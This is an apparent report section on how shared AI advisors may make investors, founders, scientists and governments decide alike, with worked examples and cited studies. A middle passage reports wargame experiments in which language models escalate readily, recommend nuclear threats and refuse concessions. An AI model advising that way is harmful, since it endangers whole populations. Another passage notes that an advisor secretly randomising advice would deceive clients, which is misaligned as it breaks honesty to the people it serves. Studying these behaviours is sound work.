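Funds now share more of their AI tools than the funds Bonelli studied did. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at funds that make substantial use of AI. Some of these funds still build their own systems, but many smaller ones rely on commercial platforms that collect data on startups. The interviewees also use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to work through pitch documents, notes and transcripts.

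People still make the final investment decisions, but they can't back a company they never see. One fund's system processes about a thousand startups a week and forwards a few dozen for human review. Another fund estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. If ten funds each let through 6% of startups, an average startup has a 46% chance of reaching at least one partner when the funds rank startups independently, but only a 6% chance when they all use the same ranking.

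Hellmann and colleagues expect funds' AI tools to become more alike, since most rely on widely available information, but they don't think investment strategies will necessarily converge. Funds can choose their own filters, and some deliberately let more weak candidates through to avoid excluding unusual founders. Their forecast is based on early adopters, who have thought harder than most funds about their settings. Funds that buy a platform and keep its default scores would have less protection against convergence.

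### The same strategy for different companies

Managers who ask a chatbot for a strategy are closer to sharing an advisor in the strict sense. Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* summarises a study she published with Romasanta and Thomas in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. They put seven strategic choices to seven models, using more than 15,000 variations of the prompts. The models almost uniformly picked the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's situation. Adding detailed information about the company shifted the answers by only about 11%.

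This is some of the most direct evidence on how much an advisor's answer depends on who is asking. That dependence is h in Kohli's formula, and Kohli had to assume a value of 0.4 for it. The 11% isn't an estimate of h, because it measures a shift in answers and h is a share of their variation, but it suggests that 0.4 may be too high for questions about strategy.

The models' advice differed on only one of the seven choices, whether to explore new options or exploit existing ones. That is the choice most relevant to new ventures. A company's willingness to try something new could therefore depend partly on which model it consults.

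Such general advice can still lead to different projects. If a battery maker and a dental software company are both told to think long term, they will build different things. Shared advice reduces variety more when competitors in one industry ask the same question, because they are choosing from similar projects.

The study measured only the models' advice, so it can't show whether managers follow it. Managers might also have heard much the same advice from a person. Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular, and companies hired such people long before chatbots existed.

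### More companies, most of them small

The best available evidence suggests that the number of new companies has risen where people use AI most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI advisors were discouraging people from starting them. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses records of every company registered in China up to the end of 2024. It compares small areas that already had many people with AI skills with areas that had few, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

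Areas with more AI skills had a sharp rise in new companies, which accounted for 6% of all new companies nationally. The whole increase came from small companies, and the number of new large ones fell. New companies also had less capital, fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. The effect was strongest for first-time founders and for businesses that needed little outside finance.

The result may partly reflect China's recovery after it ended most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022. Areas with many technology workers may have recovered faster for reasons unrelated to AI. ChatGPT was also not officially available in China, though Chinese alternatives soon followed. But businesses with more uses for AI gained the most, which makes a general recovery a less likely explanation.

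Carta, a company that manages share ownership for startups, also found a move towards smaller founding teams. According to its *Solo Founders Report* (2025), solo founders started less than a quarter of new US startups in 2019 and more than a third in the first half of 2025. The trend began before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of it. If some of these founders consult a chatbot instead of a co-founder, they replace the opinion of someone they chose with one that many other founders are also getting.

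These figures count against the fear that AI reduces the number of bets, but they don't show that AI encourages people to take risks. A founder who can write software without hiring anyone risks less money, so the same idea may become worth trying even if the founder's risk appetite and the odds stay the same. In the first calculation in the discussion of spillovers, a venture cost 1 and returned 0.6 to its founder on average. If AI cut the cost to 0.5, an honest advisor would recommend the venture.

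Cheaper development helps some ventures much more than others. AI can remove most of the cost of building a first version of booking software, but a battery company still has to build a factory. Founders who compare the two will find software more attractive than before, even if their AI advisor's answers don't favor it. Peter Walker, Carta's head of insights, offered the opinion in Fortune (2025) that "tons of companies will be doing the same thing" because AI makes products easier to build and copy. An investor in the same article compares AI with cloud computing, which also made companies cheaper to start and led to a boom in online software.

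### Advice for people already in business

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 640 small business owners in Kenya received either a standard business guide or access to an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, through WhatsApp. After five months, the mentor had made no difference to average revenue or profit.

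The average combines two opposite effects. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained a little over 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, so access to the same advisor made their results less alike. If one business earned 200 before and another earned 100, these changes would give them 230 and 92, and the stronger one would go from earning twice as much to earning two and a half times as much.

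The struggling entrepreneurs asked for roughly as much advice as the others, but on harder problems. This explanation comes from an exploratory look at their messages, so it is less certain than the main result. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may handle those problems better. The trial also recruited people who already had businesses, so it doesn't show whether a similar mentor would change how many people start one, or what kind they start.

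### Better ideas that resemble each other

Most of the evidence on the variety of ideas comes from short creative tasks. In the best-known early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. When writers could get up to five AI ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than stories written without AI. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than those written without them.

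In one experiment, participants had to design a toy from a few household items, including a brick and a fan. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed the answers and judged only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT to be unique, compared with all of those from people working without it. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

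Everyone in that experiment had the same materials and the same short request. Founders differ in what they know and whom they can sell to, and if they include those details in their questions, the answers should vary more. The results therefore apply better to people who ask for an idea without giving such details.

Business ideas also seem to gain quality and lose novelty when people use AI. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of business proposals for reusing materials and reducing waste, one from an open contest and one from people working with GPT-4. Evaluators rated the contest entries as more novel, both on average and among the most novel proposals, but rated the AI-assisted ones higher for viability, financial value and environmental value. An investor choosing one proposal at random would want an AI-assisted one. Someone looking for the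 start of a new industry might learn more from the contest entries, but only if proposals that are novel on paper are more likely to succeed in practice, which the study did not test.

### When being original pays

The storywriters had little reason to avoid each other's ideas, but a founder usually earns more from an idea that nobody else is pursuing. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied whether this incentive restores variety. In his model, stronger competition makes the work of competitors who use AI more varied, but still less varied than would be best for the group.

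A small example shows why competition helps but doesn't go far enough. Two founders each choose between idea A, worth 3, and idea B, worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. Their advisor ranks A first. If both follow the advice, they share 3 and nobody pursues B.

Now suppose each founder knows that the other has the same advice. Let p be the probability that each chooses A. In equilibrium, A and B must pay equally well on average:

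3(1 − p) + 1.5p = 2p + 1(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.8, and the two founders together earn 3.6 on average. If both chose A with probability 0.6, they would earn 3.8. They choose A too often because part of what each gains from it comes at the other's expense.

Raghavan also had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is correct and no other player gives it. A model that does well alone can do worse against competitors, because they are likely to give its best answer too. The usual tests of AI models score each answer by itself, so the model that scores best can be the wrong one for somebody who needs an original idea.

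The rules of Scattergories warn players about duplicates, but founders who ask a chatbot for ideas usually get no such warning.

### Research topics

Scientists also choose between new and familiar subjects, and their publications leave a much larger record than startups do. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and the scientists who built on it engaged 22% less with one another.

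The personal advantages are probably smaller than they look, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. That difference in adoption doesn't explain the narrowing as easily. Hao, Xu and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plentiful data, where it works best. Bonelli explains the venture capital findings in much the same way, arguing that a tool that learns from past examples is most useful where there are many of them.

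As in venture capital, scientists didn't need a shared advisor for their range of topics to narrow. The study covers all kinds of AI since 1980, and for most of that period there were no chatbots to ask for a research topic. Scientists with separate tools still moved towards the same topics because the data were there. The narrowing was also modest, at 4.6%, and with enough additional papers, science as a whole could still cover more topics than before.

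### Number, variety and boldness

Multiplying the earlier formula for the best of many attempts by the spread of quality among ventures can show how much each of these changes matters. The table starts with 100 ventures, a correlation of 0.2 and a spread of 1, and changes one value at a time. The 6% change matches the Chinese study, and the other two are only illustrations.

| Change | Expected best venture |
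|---|---|
| None | 2.24 |
| Number of ventures rises by 6% | 2.26 |
| Correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 2.10 |
| Spread of quality narrows by 10% | 2.02 |

The number of ventures is the least worrying of the three, since the evidence suggests AI increases it. But extra ventures are a weak substitute for different ones. Offsetting the rise in correlation in the table would take about two thirds more ventures, not 6% more. Better advice could offset it more easily, by raising the quality of every venture by about 0.14 standard deviations.

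In the experiments, people who take ideas from the same model consistently produce more similar work. Actual ventures may not become more similar, because founders add their own knowledge and investors using data tools now reach people and places they used to overlook. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the ventures of founders who share an advisor, so the 0.3 in the table could be too high or too low.

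The evidence of a loss is strongest for boldness, though most of it concerns the people who finance ventures rather than those who start them. Bonelli found fewer rare successes among the companies that data-driven funds chose, while Crumling found more among a small group of distant companies. The fall in new large companies in China fits a move away from expensive projects, but size is a poor measure of boldness because a founder with little capital can try something very unusual, and a large new company may resemble many existing ones.

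## When governments take the same advice

A government that tries an unusual policy takes a risk much like a founder's, and other governments can copy the policy if it works. But there are only about 200 national governments, and one mistaken policy can affect a whole population. Many officials now consult AI, though they mostly describe using it for smaller tasks than choosing a policy.

### What officials ask

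In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that this puts AI level with experts and web searches.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report, gives examples of lawmakers consulting AI. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about public health insurance on long drives. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up houses. A subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. Lawmakers still make the decisions in these cases, but committees that accept the same suggestions will hear from the same experts. House guidance bars staff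 from letting AI finalise legislation, though most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules. In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI to research policy and write bills.

Heads of government reveal less about how they use AI. President Trump said in September 2026 that he uses AI but declined to say how (Han, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, 2026). In November, Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech by the British prime minister and hadn't used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

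Several governments are rolling out one AI assistant across their civil service. In February 2025 Malaysia announced access to Google's Gemini for about 445,000 officials, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia rolls out generative AI tool to 445,000 civil servants* (2025). Australia's Department of Finance (2026) planned to expand its GovAI Chat from 5,000 users in April 2026 to up to 20,000 from July. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* describes a Japanese assistant that is spreading to other ministries. The OECD's *The Interministerial AI Assistant* (2026) describes a French one that helps officials write, summarise and find information.

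Summaries can influence a decision without recommending anything. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out that a model can search more text than a team could read and give experts a first overview to question. Experts can question what the model includes more easily than what it leaves out. Some governments restrict such uses. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish departments allow certain AI tools but forbid civil servants to use them to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists.

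One institution's AI spending can be concentrated among a few suppliers. The US House of Representatives spent $113,740 on identifiable AI tools in a year, according to a CNBC analysis reported by Gizmodo. Of that, $100,580 went to ChatGPT and the rest to Claude. The total must therefore exclude the 6,000 Microsoft Copilot licences that the House bought.

### One chatbot, opposite answers

In October 2026, rival politicians in South Korea publicly consulted the same model about the same dispute. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two investigative agencies to attend cabinet meetings, and critics said this would threaten the agencies' independence. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee posted an answer from Gemini saying the critics' claim contradicted the law that places the agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then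 asked Gemini and posted answers that supported their side. One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

Some of these answers are compatible, since a president can have legal authority to do something that still damages trust. Lee had asked about the law and his opponents about trust, so consulting the same advisor brought them no closer to agreement. Lee had been calling since January for the agency heads to attend, so he did not get the idea from Gemini. His office said he had only checked legal facts. Politicians who consult a chatbot to win an argument are unlikely to converge, but officials are more likely to do so on routine questions, where they have no position yet and ask in neutral terms.

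### The tariff formula of April 2025

In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs on almost all its trading partners. It calculated many of the rates by dividing the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country and halving the result. A country that sold the US $100 of goods and bought $40 of US goods would get a rate of 30%.

Commentators noticed that chatbots proposed a method similar to the official one for setting US tariffs. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* reports that most chatbots recommend the official method. People Matters' *Were the new US tariffs calculated using ChatGPT output?* found the official formula close to ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT's also accounted for how buyers respond to prices.

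The similarity doesn't show that anyone in the government used a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade deficit into a tariff, so officials could easily have thought of it themselves. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that officials asked a chatbot, and that they would arrive at this formula 60% of the time with a chatbot and 30% of the time without one. Seeing the formula should raise the observer's estimate only to 46%. If officials were equally likely to choose the formula with or without a chatbot, the estimate should stay at 30%.

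The episode is better evidence about chatbots than about the White House. If several governments had asked chatbots for a quick way to set tariffs, they might all have received the same crude formula.

### Has policy become more alike?

There is almost no direct evidence that AI advice has made governments' policies converge. In the closest test, the blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and every bill proposed since January 2023 through an AI detector. The detector classed 25% of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months as AI-generated. Most of these were written additions, such as tributes and commentary, and few were floor speeches.

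Decker then had Claude rate the political position of each text. Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Substantive bills showed no such shift, which is mildly reassuring, but their average position could stay the same while the bills became more alike. The detector also recognises only wording, so it cannot detect when a lawmaker takes an idea from a chatbot and has staff write the bill.

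AI may be increasing the number of legislative proposals. Gizmodo reports that, by one count, requests for legislation in 2025 were up 72% on the same period in 2023, and that congressional drafters see AI-generated text entering bills. Decker found that members who use AI don't introduce more bills, after accounting for their earlier output. Both can be true if many requests never become bills.

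*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* examined more than 600 state bills about AI from 2017 to 2025 and found that states rarely copied each other's text, apart from definitions. But two states can adopt the same policy in different words. A better test would compare governments that gave officials an assistant at different times, as Baldinger did with investors, and measure whether their policies became more similar afterwards, but nobody seems to have done this.

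### Governments as laboratories

Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court argued in 1932 that a state can serve as a laboratory, trying a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Ten states that try ten policies learn something about all ten. If they all try the same one, they learn more precisely whether it works but learn nothing about the other nine. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* formalizes this argument in a model where a central government can test only one policy at a time, while local governments can test several. In the model, each local policymaker also learns more from a unique experiment than from repeating a neighbour's.

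Policies can also vary too much. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, show that districts may choose policies their neighbours can't use, so that the neighbours run their own experiments instead of waiting for others' results.

Suppose a trial costs a state 3 units and has a 50% chance of producing a policy that works. A working policy is worth 10 units to any state it fully suits.

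1. State B plans a trial of a policy that would suit both states. If state A waits and copies any success, it expects 5. If A also runs a trial, the chance that at least one works rises to 75%, but A expects only 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. A therefore waits, and B expects 5 − 3 = 2.
2. B switches to a design that would be worth only 6 to A. Waiting now gives A only 3. Running its own trial gives A 5 from its own possible success, plus 1.5 from copying B if only B succeeds, minus the cost of 3, or 3.5 in total. A therefore runs a trial.
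3. If A's design is likewise worth only 6 to B, both states expect 3.5. They would each expect 4.5 if both tested policies that suited both, but then each would have a reason to wait for the other.

According to Callander and Harstad's 2012 draft, the problem gets worse as districts become more similar, because each has to distort its policy further to make it unattractive to the other.

A shared advisor could help by steering states towards designs that others can use. But an accurate advisor might tell each of two states that waiting is worth 5 and a trial only 4.5. If both wait, each expecting the other to run a trial, both get nothing.

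Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to impose one policy on all districts after they have experimented. Under this arrangement, districts compete to have their own policy chosen, which gives them a reason to run trials and to pick designs that others would accept. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes the gradual centralisation of US policy as this kind of process. An AI advisor that recommends one policy to every state makes policy uniform before the states have experimented, and without the competition that encourages them to do so.

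### Few governments, large mistakes

Weak correlation does less damage in a small group than in a large one. At an average correlation of 0.05, the world's nine nuclear-armed states are equivalent to about 6.4 independent ones, but at 0.3, to only about 2.6. However, with so few governments, one bad decision can do great harm by itself.

Failed policies also disappear more slowly than failed companies. A company with a bad product loses customers to competitors, but most people can't easily change governments, and those who benefit from a bad policy will defend it.

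One faulty tool can affect everyone who depends on a government office. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation from October 2026, found that Britain's Home Office uses two AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy. Subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Human caseworkers make mistakes too, but a shared tool that misstates the conditions in one country could repeat the error in every claim from that country. The government also offers the public a Claude-based chatbot in its GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

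Governments also react to each other's decisions. One country's tariff can provoke another's, and in a military crisis the reaction may come within hours.

### How readily models escalate

Early experiments found that language models were quick to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, make military and foreign policy decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in 12 newer models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

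The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, varied the country asking for advice, and asked every question five times. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Developers have since released more capable models. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be.

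Models play differently when they have to win. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of them. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The game rewarded victory and no real people could die, so these rates are a poor guide to how models would advise a government.

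Deadlines make models more aggressive. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation in Payne's games was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models went to war in 65% of ordinary games and in every game they knew would last exactly ten periods. Letting them communicate cut the rate of war to 42.5%.

### If rivals ask the same model

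Suppose two rival governments follow their AI advisors, and each advisor recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time. The table compares independent advice with identical advice.

| Outcome | Independent advice | Identical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side makes a threat | 64% | 80% |
| Only one side does | 32% | 0% |
| Both sides do | 4% | 20% |

Identical advice makes a peaceful outcome more likely, but it also makes a mutual threat five times as likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often a threat from one side provokes the other. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so one-sided threats seldom ended the confrontation. If real governments responded the same way, preventing one-sided threats would be a large benefit.

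But two governments that use the same model wouldn't get identical advice. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when advising the United States (about 10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

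Payne also had each model play one game against a copy of itself. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. These two games used different scenarios, so the difference may not come from the models. But GPT-5.2 also played Claude in the scenario it had played against itself, and that game reached tactical nuclear use. Sharing an advisor seems to calm a crisis only if the advisor is restrained, and GPT-5.2 might not have stayed restrained under a deadline.

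Rivals could understand each other better if they used the same model. Payne describes GPT-5.2 wrongly assuming that Claude reasoned as it did, and mistaking Claude's deliberate escalation for incompetence. The assumption would have been more accurate if GPT-5.2 had faced a copy of itself.

But rivals could also misread a crisis in the same way. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each point. The models first predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, and later described a longer, wider one. They were less reliable about ambiguous politics among several parties than about economics and logistics. If both governments hear that a crisis will soon be over, each may think it safe to push a little harder. With different advisors, one of them might get a warning.

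### Where caution should be uniform

On some questions, identical cautious advice is welcome. Jensen and colleagues also asked whether countries such as Japan, Brazil and Iran should pursue nuclear weapons, and every model advised against it in at least 99% of answers. If every government followed that advice, their policies would vary somewhat less, but few people would object.

Advice that looks cautious to each government can still be harmful when both follow it. When asked whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, GLM advised against it in 72% of answers and Gemini in 69%. Refusing protects a government from the risk that the other side will cheat, but if both refuse, there is no agreement. The answer options explain part of this result. When the researchers added "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed cooperation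 with conditions each time.

Uniform caution makes the most sense when a single failure could do irreversible harm to people who had no say in the decision, as with using a nuclear weapon or releasing an engineered virus. It makes much less sense for a new way of running job centres or issuing building permits, which a state can try in one county, measure, and abandon if it fails. The legal scholars Wiseman and Owen argue that risk aversion and free-riding already discourage US states from experimenting, and that federal agencies designed and largely ran many of the rigorous experiments that have taken place. An advisor that recommended caution about everything would worsen this shortage of state experiments, while one that helped officials design small trials could reduce it.

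A national pension reform is harder to classify because it affects almost everyone and may take decades to judge. A government considering one would learn most from countries that have already chosen differently.

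## Ways to keep decisions varied, and what they cost

Using more AI providers makes advice more varied only to the extent that their models differ. On most tests, the errors of models from different providers correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5. By Kohli's formula, this correlation limits the effective number of providers to about 3.5, no matter how many there are.

### More providers or more varied rules

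Kohli tested using more providers and several other remedies in paired simulations. Both runs in a pair had the same share returns and clients, so any difference came from the remedy. The table shows how much each remedy changed the extreme five-day falls that the software causes, and how it affected clients' welfare, measured as a yearly return after a deduction for risk.

| Remedy | Extreme selling | Clients' welfare, basis points a year |
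|---|---|---|
| Ten equally large providers | +0.2% | +3 |
| More personal views (h raised from 0.4 to 0.8) | +6% | +41 |
| Large random noise added to each client's views | +12% | −226 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +40 |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% | −2 |
| Limit on the software's share of trading in busy periods | −35% | 0 |
| The last three together | −63% | +36 |

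Adding more providers made no measurable difference, because the selling came from automatic rules and not from clients' views. Varying the settings of those rules worked best of the single remedies in the table, because it makes some clients sell earlier and others later. In Kohli's equations, half of the clients have a volatility target proportional to the share of their money in stocks. Without varied settings, a cautious client with 30% in stocks and a bold one with 90% both start selling when the market's volatility passes about 20%.

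The rule that halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss already makes cautious and bold clients sell at different times, because the market has to fall by about 50% before the cautious client loses that much, but only by about 17% before the bold one does. Varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65% when Kohli gave every client a volatility target, but made no clear difference when every client had a loss limit instead. With loss limits, spreading out the trades worked better.

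The combined remedy cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Its effect on clients' welfare was too uncertain to call a gain or a loss. Some clients can also be worse off even when the average client is not. A client who wanted a volatility limit of 12% and gets 15% carries more risk than they asked for, and someone who sells over five days in a real crash may get a worse price each day. Each client would prefer to sell at once while everyone else waits, so a platform would have to apply the delay to all of them.

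These results come from software that trades by itself. An advisor whose clients place their own orders could still suggest different stop-loss levels to different people, or recommend selling in stages.

Having more providers limits the damage when one of them is wrong about the whole market. Kohli also recommends varied models to prevent crowding into particular shares, but the simulations offer little support for this. Even when the software acted strongly on its views, ten equal providers reduced price distortions between shares by only 5%. More personal views reduced them by 15%.

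When several providers are available, clients can get better advice by averaging the answers of two models. Suppose the two models' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If half the clients use each model, the error in one client's advice has a variance of 1, and the error in the group's average has a variance of 0.75. If every client averages the two models' answers, both variances are 0.75. Each client's advice improves and the group's average is no worse, but clients must pay for a second subscription. They also all get the same recommendation, which is a loss for a group looking for unusual ideas.

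### Advice that fits the client's risk appetite

Advisors could also adapt to each client's risk appetite, so that a provider's default doesn't spread to people it doesn't suit. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model developed elsewhere may have a very different risk tolerance from its user's, and that the difference is hard to identify or correct.

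Giving a model examples of the client's choices doesn't seem to be enough to make it choose as the client would. Wang and colleagues tried to make models follow a chosen utility function by putting up to 40 of its choices between lotteries into the prompt, but the models got no better at matching it. Further training worked much better. The researchers showed each model pairs of lotteries and trained it to prefer the one the function had picked. For logarithmic utility, Llama 3.1 8B then matched the function's choice 92% of the time. The best possible score was about 94%, because the target choices were partly random.

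Training a separate model for every client would be expensive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model with a risk setting, α, that users can change afterwards. Training repeats three steps:

1. The researchers' program draws a request and a value of α at random.
2. The model writes several answers, and a second model scores them.
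3. The program adjusts the model to raise the average score of the worst answers, where α is the fraction that counts as worst.

At α = 0.05 only the worst 5% of answers count, and at α = 1 all answers count. A small added network converts α into changes in the model's parameters. This controlled the model's behaviour more reliably than stating the risk level in the prompt. The single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each setting. Most experiments used a tiny model with 70 million parameters, though Liu and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B.

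That research deals with the risk that a model writes something harmful, not the risk that a client loses money. The same measure could rank investments, but it handles long shots badly. The battery venture, which costs 1 and has a 10% chance of paying 20, gains 1 on average. Averaged over the worst 90% of outcomes, it loses 1, and the average becomes positive only when α is above about 0.95. Doubling the stake doubles the average for every α, so an advisor that used this measure alone would recommend staking either nothing or everything, never the 5% that suits a client with logarithmic utility. Training on utility functions, as Wang and colleagues did, is a better starting point for financial advice.

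Even when an advisor's recommendations perfectly match each client's appetite for risk, the clients still share the same beliefs about returns. Suppose the advisor expects shares to return 5% above cash, with a standard deviation of 20%. By the mean-variance formula, a client with a risk aversion of 2.5 should hold 50% in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 25%. If the advisor lowers its forecast to 3%, these fall to 30% and 15%. Both clients then sell two fifths of their shares on the same day, and any error in the new forecast affects them both.

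Changing a model's appetite for risk may also change its beliefs. After Wang and colleagues trained a model to seek risk, it rated risky situations as less dangerous on a separate questionnaire. A bold client using such a model would be told that risks are smaller than they are. The training also changed answers about money much more than answers about health or social risks, so it might not carry over to a question about quitting a job. A safer design would estimate the odds with one model for all clients and apply each client's appetite for risk in a separate calculation.

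### Splitting a group on purpose

An advisor could create variety by randomly choosing which option to recommend to each client. Biologists call a similar strategy bet-hedging. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan argued in *Adaptive "Coin-Flipping"* (1982) that natural selection can favour organisms that behave at random, even when one behaviour gives each individual more offspring on average. *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, presents a general model in which randomizing helps when the same events affect everyone who makes the same choice.

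Suppose each member of a group chooses A or B every year. Each year is equally likely to be good or bad, and it is the same for everybody. The table shows how the group's size changes.

| Group's choice | Good year | Bad year | Average | Size after ten good and ten bad years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A | × 1.8 | × 0.5 | × 1.15 | 35 |
| Everyone chooses B | × 0.8 | × 1.3 | × 1.05 | 148 |
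| Half choose each | × 1.3 | × 0.9 | × 1.10 | 481 |

A has the highest average, but a group that always chooses it shrinks, because a good year followed by a bad one multiplies its size by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. A group whose members split between the options grows, because the same two years multiply its size by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. If each member had good and bad years independently of the others, the group's growth would depend only on the average, and everyone should choose A.

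The example applies to investors if the figures are returns on savings, but they don't need a random advisor. An investor who can put half their money into each option and rebalance every year gets the same growth as the group that splits. Randomizing is useful mainly for choices that a person can't divide, such as which company to start.

Choosing by coin toss also leaves most participants poorer. If each member puts everything into A or B by a fresh coin toss every year, the group's total wealth still grows from 100 to about 481. But a typical member's wealth falls from 100 to about 72, and those who guessed right many times by luck own most of the total. Natural selection depends on the total number of descendants, so this inequality doesn't matter in the biological case. Most founders would have no reason to accept the coin toss unless they all shared their gains, through taxes or a common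 fund.

### Worse odds for one client

In the example, an advisor that steers a client to B lowers that client's expected return for the year from 15% to 5%, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. A professional financial advisor in Britain or the United States has a duty to act in the client's interest, and recommending B for the sake of variety would be hard to reconcile with that duty. Doing it secretly would also deceive the client.

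Clients could agree to let their advisors randomize recommendations, since a group in which everyone accepts some randomness can do better than one in which nobody does. But each client does best when only other people's advisors randomize. Clients who knew about the policy could ask again until they got the answer they wanted, or switch to a provider that always recommends the favourite.

The conflict nearly disappears when the advisor is unsure which option is better. Suppose it estimates that A will return 1 percentage point more than B, with a standard error of 2 points. If errors are normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that B is actually better. The advisor could recommend B to 31% of its clients, lowering the average client's expected return by about 0.31 points. This method, called Thompson sampling, never costs more than 17% of the standard error on average, whatever the estimated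 gap. If A's estimated lead is three standard errors, only about one client in 700 gets B.

Similarly, doctors in medical trials assign treatments at random when they don't know which is better, and they ask patients for consent. An advisor that followed this principle would need an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty, because an overconfident advisor would recommend the same option to nearly everyone.

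Randomizing also spreads out the consequences of a mistaken belief, which matching clients' risk appetites can't do. Kohli's noise backfired because it made clients trade constantly. With the most noise, they replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once. Varying the rule settings also randomizes advice, but each client kept the same setting. An advisor should therefore randomize once for each decision and not change its recommendation every day.

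The advisor can avoid most of the conflict by presenting several options with their odds. The client sees which option has the best odds and decides for themselves whether to take a different one. Clients with different knowledge and tastes will often choose differently, but they have some extra reading to do.

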